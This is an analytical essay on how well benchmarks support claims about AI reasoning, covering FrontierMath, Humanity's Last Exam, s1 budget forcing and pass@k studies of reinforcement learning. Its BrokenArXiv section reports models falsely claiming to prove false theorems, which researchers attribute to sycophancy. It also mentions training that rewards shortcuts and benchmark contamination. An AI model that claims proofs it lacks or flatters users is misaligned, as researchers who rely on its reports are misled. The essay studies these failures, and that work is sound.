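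The scores are fairly rough. Every easy and medium score in the paper is a multiple of 1/71, so the researchers apparently tested about 71 problems in each of those tiers rather than the whole collection. With a sample that small, the 53% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

The study's results by type of problem support the skeptics better than its results by difficulty. Medalists from programming olympiads labeled each problem by what it mainly requires. Knowledge-heavy problems need a known technique, logic-heavy problems need a long and careful derivation, and observation-heavy problems need a single insight, after which the program is short.

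One observation-heavy problem is a game on a row of red and blue cells. Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighboring cells white, with Alice moving first. At least one of the two cells must be red on Alice's turn and blue on Bob's, and whoever can't move loses. The player whose color has more cells at the start wins. If there are equally many red and blue cells, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which the colors alternate, and the values of those stretches eventually repeat in a cycle of 34 as the length grows. A contestant who notices all this can write the solution in about twenty lines of code.

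Most models rated below 1500 on problems of this kind, including game theory and puzzles that fit no standard category, far below their ratings on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. People find these problems easier on average. The ones that fit no standard category have a mean difficulty rating of 1578, compared with 2629 for problems about segment trees (a standard data structure), on which models did well. This pattern would be expected if models depend heavily on techniques they have seen many times, and it supports the "novel insight" entry in the 2026 report fairly directly.

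The lack of tools may explain part of the weakness, though. Most people wouldn't deduce the cycle of 34. The intended approach is to write a quick program that works out the game for short rows, then look for a pattern in its output. Human contestants can do that, but a model without tools has to work out the table of results itself.

These scores also come from models available in spring 2025. The version of *LiveCodeBench Pro* in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, has the same 53% and 0%. Olympiad scores rose so much over the following year that models in 2026 may not have the same weakness.

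### Wrong answers and hidden problems

Humanity's Last Exam has over 2,500 questions written by experts in more than 100 subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe the questions as novel. They report that the best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, while models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly.

Some of the official answers are probably wrong. Earlier in the same paragraph, the writers cite a study by the research organization FutureHouse, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*, to support the general point that evaluations have shortcomings, but they don't connect it with the 26%. If FutureHouse is right, a perfect chemist would score only about 70% on the chemistry questions. Wrong answers can also help to detect leaks, because a model that gives the official wrong answer has either made the same mistake as the question's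 author or seen the answer before.

This exam covers so many subjects that specialist knowledge can raise a model's score a lot. FrontierMath is aimed more directly at reasoning. In the technical supplement to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a set of unpublished problems vetted by over 60 mathematicians. The best models scored under 2% when it came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in tests by Epoch AI.

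The supplement also says that about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the IMO, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the remaining quarter are research questions that would take top mathematicians hours or days. A model that solved every olympiad-level problem and nothing else would also score about 25%. GPT-5 probably solved a wider mix, since the writers mention some success on the hardest tier, but its overall score doesn't show how many research questions it solved. The writers say the problems need "creative proof strategies", but a model has to supply only a final answer, a format that *Proof or Bluff?* criticizes.

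FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement, although Epoch AI could look for signs by comparing OpenAI's scores on problems the company had seen with its scores on problems it hadn't. The 2026 report doesn't mention the arrangement when it describes FrontierMath, even though the 25% score came from an OpenAI model.

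### Research questions and false theorems

MathArena also makes new problems from recent research papers. For a test called ArXivMath, an AI model drafts questions from the papers' abstracts, automated checks remove those that follow from earlier work, and a person reviews the rest. Each question has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. The models being tested can't search the web, because they could then look up the paper. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of 103 questions from January to April 2026.

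That is impressive, because mathematicians had thought these answers worth a paper. But answering such a question is easier than doing the research behind it, because someone has already decided what to ask and established that a neat answer exists. A model might work out a few small cases, find a formula that fits them and give the right answer without establishing why it is true. The judges in *Proof or Bluff?* saw models do this on olympiad problems, where it earned few points because the models had to prove the formula.

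BrokenArXiv tests whether models know when a proof has failed. The researchers take a result from a recent abstract, change it so that it is false, and ask the model to prove it. The model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. It fails if it claims to have a proof. Here are four models' scores, next to their scores on the 2026 USAMO:

| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
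|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but it also claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. In a student, this would raise doubts about how well they understood proof. A more charitable reading, similar to the one for Apple's irrelevant clauses, is that the model may have learned from olympiad problems to assume that any statement it is asked to prove is true. That assumption is safe in contests but not in research. The researchers themselves attribute the failures to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user seems to want.

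GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4, though the two did almost equally well on the olympiad. This suggests that the fault comes more from how developers train models than from a fixed limit on the models' mathematical ability. Anyone who uses a model for research still can't trust its claim to have proved something without checking the proof.

Formal proofs avoid this problem, because a computer checks every step. In MathArena's ArXivLean test, models must prove recent research results in Lean, a programming language for such proofs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved seven of the 41 problems (17%). The low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a single problem can require thousands of lines of code, including definitions that nobody has written in Lean before, and the models had a limited budget. A proof that passes is still strong evidence of good reasoning, because the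 checker rejects invalid steps.

### Whose insight has to be new

Olympiad contestants have to find ideas that are new to them, though not to whoever wrote the problem. If that is what "novel insight" means, the entry in the 2026 report was doubtful from the start, because the same edition includes the IMO results. Bengio and colleagues could defend the entry only by pointing out that those systems were specialized for mathematics. That defense doesn't apply to GPT-5.4's olympiad score, because GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model and experts reviewed its proofs. The Putnam result is clearer evidence against recall, but it came from a system set up for writing proofs, so it counts less against a claim about general-purpose AI.

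Several other results are weak evidence against the entry. GPT-5.5 scores 97% on recent school competitions that require only a final answer, but many of those problems can be solved with well-practiced techniques. Specialist knowledge can raise a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 scores 25% on FrontierMath, but OpenAI has had access to the problems, which weakens that evidence.

The best support for the entry comes from the observation-heavy programming problems and from the models that kept trying the same wrong proof. Both results predate the IMO gold medals. They supported the entry reasonably well in early 2025, but much less well by the time it appeared in February 2026.

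If the insight has to be new to everyone, only new discoveries count. The 2026 report says, citing a company's own work, that AI systems have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. It adds that such advances often depend less on the model than on the system around it. If a system generates a huge number of candidates and keeps the best, it is hard to tell whether the model had an insight or the search found one.

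Results are also hard to attribute when people work with the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites papers in which the mathematicians Johannes Schmitt and Edgar Dobriban describe new results they obtained with AI help. A formal proof can show that a result is correct, but not whether the model supplied the insight. To judge that, a reader would need to see the whole exchange, including the suggestions the mathematician rejected.

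The entry also mentions "heavy compositional reasoning", which olympiads hardly test because their solutions fit on a few pages. The long puzzles in Apple's study test it more directly, and there the models struggled at least partly with carrying out a known procedure. The entry is harder to correct because it combines two claims, and evidence against the first doesn't affect the second.

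## What reasoning training adds and how far it carries over

The 2026 report's section on capabilities by 2030 contains the most testable version of the dispute. Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about whether reasoning gains will generalize beyond mathematics and programming, and that most of the evidence comes from those two fields. They suggest testing legal and scientific reasoning. For example, researchers could compare a model's scores on legal questions before and after training it on mathematics.

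The First Key Update stated more confidently that mathematical reasoning "also improves performance in other domains", such as verifying safety-critical software, solving scientific problems and contributing to AI research. It cited a survey and a position paper on formal mathematics. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues treated the question as open. The later wording is safer because verifying software largely means proving things about it, so success there is weak evidence of transfer to a field like law.

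### The references behind the disagreement

The 2026 report cites three company publications for its statement that most evidence comes from mathematics and programming. One is OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1, which the report also cites for its claim that more computing power during use can improve a model's answers. The other two are Google DeepMind announcements about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and Gemini Deep Think reached gold in 2025.

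The olympiad results are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but they can't show whether that ability carries over to other fields. They also can't show that evidence from other fields is scarce, which would take a survey of the research. The silver medal is an odd example of general reasoning because the First Key Update lists the system behind it among those that pair a general-purpose model with proof-checking software.

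The pessimistic possibility appears in one of four scenarios for 2030 the OECD developed for the report. In "Progress slows", AI systems become useful assistants that excel at standard forms of structured reasoning but lack a robust ability to learn new skills. One reason is that reasoning systems "fail to generalise as well as hoped". This is an assumption of the scenario rather than a forecast, and the writers consider all four plausible.

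Two references follow that phrase. One, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, is about how data quality and training strategies affect scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its computing power and its performance. This reference probably supports the other half of the sentence, about progress slowing in general.

The other, *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, bears directly on generalization. Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two puzzles using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. One puzzle is about scheduling activities, and the other is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which means picking as many numbers as possible that rise from left to right and skipping the rest. In the list 7, 2, 9, 3, 4, the answer is 2, 3, 4. A model that started with the first number and kept each number larger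 than the last one it kept would answer 7, 9. This shortcut works on some lists but fails on others.

Alam and Rastogi found that training raised scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb rather than teaching new strategies. If a gain doesn't reflect a sound method even for the puzzle, it is unlikely to help with legal questions. Still, the study covers two puzzles, both mathematical, so it supports the scenario's assumption only indirectly.

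### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

The 2026 report illustrates the effect of longer thinking with a chart from a small experiment. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They narrowed these to 1,000 by dropping questions that either of two standard models could solve, then picking from 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long chains of thought. They then trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set in 26 minutes on 16 chips, using distillation without reinforcement learning.

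They controlled thinking time with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the thinking, they insert the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, they block that marker and add the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and produces the end marker. After "Wait" replaces the marker, the model rereads the word and finds the third r.

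The researchers tested the model on the 2024 AIME, the school competition that Apple's researchers had also considered, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Test | Before training | After training | With longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Bengio and colleagues write under the chart that more computing time leads to "substantially better results". That fairly describes the whole curve, but part of the curve comes from cutting the model off early. Making the model continue past the point where it would have stopped raised its score by two AIME problems and six science questions. Two problems out of 30 could easily be luck. The gain also leveled off by the time the researchers had blocked six of the model's attempts to stop, and blocking too many can send it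 into a loop.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from length alone. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the model write freely and kept only answers under a certain length, raising the limit lowered the scores. They suspect that the model writes short chains when it is on the right track from the start, and long ones when it has to go back and fix a mistake. Longer thinking can therefore improve an answer even though, among the chains a model writes freely, the longer ones are more often wrong.

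### What longer thinking shows about recall

The model's weights are the same whether it thinks briefly or at length, so thinking longer doesn't give it any more leaked material to remember. A model that remembered only the final answer could give it immediately. If the model's score rises with thinking time, it is probably doing something other than recalling that answer.

One of its AIME solutions shows what that can look like. Two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The model works through small stacks one by one and finds that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. It identifies the alternating gaps of 3 and 2 and counts 809 such sizes.

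But a model that had memorized a full solution would also need time to write it out. If the researchers stopped it halfway, it would have to guess, so its score would also rise with thinking time. The same is true of a model that adapts a memorized solution to a similar problem. The curve is therefore much stronger evidence against recall of final answers alone than against recall of worked solutions.

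Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions whose wording overlapped with the tests. This filtering covered the data they added, but not the text Qwen's developers had already used to train the model. The 2024 AIME took place early that year, so that text may have included solutions. If it did, the model benefited little from them before the extra training, since it solved only eight problems at that point.

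The training set is more informative than the curve. The researchers graded only 53.6% of its answers as correct. A model trained on all 59,029 questions instead of 1,000 solved just one more AIME problem. If the model had been learning mathematical content, the wrong answers should have hurt its performance, and 59 times as many examples should have helped much more. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from its pre-training text, and that their examples merely activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states this more firmly, describing the same result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights".

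*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which reinforcement learning on one or two mathematics problems worked as well as training on thousands. One of these was a simple algebra problem with a physics background, which the model could almost solve before training. Its official answer was 12.8, though a more precise calculation gives 12.7. A single such problem can't have taught the model much mathematics.

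Other results fit the idea of activation less well. If training only switched on an existing ability, the number and choice of examples should make less difference than they did. Training on 1,000 randomly selected questions got the model to only 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50% for the chosen set. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with about 800,000 examples reached 72.6%. The teacher may matter too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up called s1.1, which used R1's reasoning chains instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it the better model.

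### One success in a hundred attempts

A more direct way to find out what reasoning training adds is to give a model without it many attempts at a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

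Training can raise a model's score on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. Here is an invented case with two problems, A and B. Before training, the model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero:

| Attempts | A before | B before | Average before | A after | B after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
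| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | about 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | about 100% | 87% | 93% | about 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and geometry problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The untrained version of a model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could.

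A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school word problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The AIME sample is very small, but the programming results point the same way, and it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

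The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. They also measured how likely the model was, before reinforcement learning, to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these likelihoods were well within its usual range. They checked only two problems this way, so the pass@k curves are better evidence.

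#### Why training might narrow a model

The narrowing may result from how this training works. In the researchers' own training runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight attempts is right is only 15%. Otherwise, the model gets no reward for that problem, while it keeps getting rewards for the methods that solve easier ones. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 48%. Yue and colleagues tried 32 and found that pass@k improved slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher.

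The researchers also tracked a training run over time. The success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling. This is some evidence that longer training of the same kind wouldn't help. But the run used only 2,000 problems, and the researchers leave open whether training on a much larger scale could eventually take a model beyond what it could do at the start. Their conclusion covers current methods on fairly small models, and they call for better exploration and larger training runs.

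*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Both positions can be right. If a model gets no reward on hard problems because it almost never solves them, training it on easier ones first might raise its success rate enough for it to learn from the hard ones.

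#### What the pass@k result means for the dispute

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that models memorize. A model without reasoning training that solves a problem once in 50 attempts may have recalled the solution or worked it out, and pass@k does not distinguish between the two. The question then is what models learn in pre-training. The study of influential documents in pre-training data mostly found explanations of how to solve problems rather than answers.

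Reasoning training still matters when a model without it gets the right answer once in 50 attempts, because somebody who asks for a diagnosis can't tell which of the 50 answers is right. Muennighoff and colleagues found that taking a vote among up to 64 answers from the untrained Qwen model didn't bring it up to the level of their trained model. A right answer that comes up once in 50 attempts would lose such a vote. Rare successes matter much more where a program can check the answers. An attacker who can test whether malicious code works needs it to work only once, so an evaluator who gives each model a single attempt could underrate the danger.

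By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 performed well above its pre-distillation version, however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher. The examples used to train s1 also came from a stronger teacher, so s1 may have learned new ways of reasoning as well as activating abilities it already had. The result doesn't show where R1 got its own methods, but R1 is a far larger model and may have learned them in pre-training.

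### From mathematics to science and pictures

The science scores in the 2026 report's chart aren't a clean test of transfer from mathematics to science. The s1 training set was mostly mathematical but also included biology, physics and other sciences. Some science questions are also largely mathematics. In one that the model solved, it had to find the energy levels of a particle, and the hint was to rewrite a formula in different coordinates.

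Other models' scores suggest that the two abilities can come apart. Muennighoff and colleagues give these results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| s1 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| o1-mini | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% |

o1-mini beat o1-preview by 25 points in mathematics and trailed it by 13 in science. The likely reason is that science questions need a lot of specialist knowledge, which longer thinking can't supply and smaller models tend to lack. For comparison, experts with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 69.7% on the science questions.

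The one-example study provides better evidence of transfer, because the model trained only on mathematics and still improved on some reasoning tasks outside it. If that training mostly activates habits such as working step by step, those habits should help elsewhere too, most of all in fields where the model already has the knowledge but fails to use it.

Citing *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* by Cai, Wang and colleagues, the First Key Update reports that even leading models perform much worse than humans on simple spatial tasks, such as recognizing different views of the same object, but it gives no figures for either. Bengio and colleagues present this as a limit on reasoning, but a model could also fail because it misreads the picture, however well it reasons. Poor vision can't fully explain models' spatial errors, though, because Boye and Moell found them in word problems too.

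Yue and colleagues trained an image-reading model on geometry problems, then tested it on other mathematics problems with pictures. Their "out of domain" test for text models was also a mathematics benchmark, though a different one from the training set. A model could do well on either test without having learned anything useful outside mathematics, so these results don't settle how far reasoning training carries over.

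The 2026 report also cites a study that found models reason more effectively in languages with plenty of training text. A person who learned long division in English can do it in Swahili if they speak both. The gap in models suggests that their reasoning is partly tied to the language they learned it in, although they may just understand the questions less well in languages with less training text.

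Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond mathematics and programming. The First Key Update reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete may be growing at a similar rate in visual computer use and self-driving, from a lower starting point, but describes the evidence for this as less robust. This evidence also can't show that reasoning training is the cause, since developers improve their systems for those tasks in other ways.

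### When no program can check the answer

Reasoning training relies on automatic checks, but no program can check whether a legal opinion, a business strategy or a scientific hypothesis is right. For such work, a model must either apply what it learned on checkable problems or get feedback from another source.

Whether a model carries anything over from reasoning training may depend on how it learned to get its rewards. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studies this with artificial tasks designed to reveal which strategy a model uses. Its theoretical analysis explains how reinforcement learning can favor strategies that generalize, even when nothing in the training specifically encourages them. Alam and Rastogi saw training favor shortcuts instead. The two results are compatible, because a shortcut earns the same reward as a sound method whenever both give the right answer. Which one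 a model learns probably depends on how often the shortcut fails on the training problems.

The other option is to replace the checking program with a model that judges answers. The technical supplement to the 2026 report describes this approach as largely theoretical. It could work where judging an answer is easier than writing one, as it often is for a proof. A legal opinion may be no easier to judge than to write, since a careful reader has to look up the cases and consider arguments that the writer left out. A model that skipped this work would reward a fluent opinion even if it relied on a made-up case.
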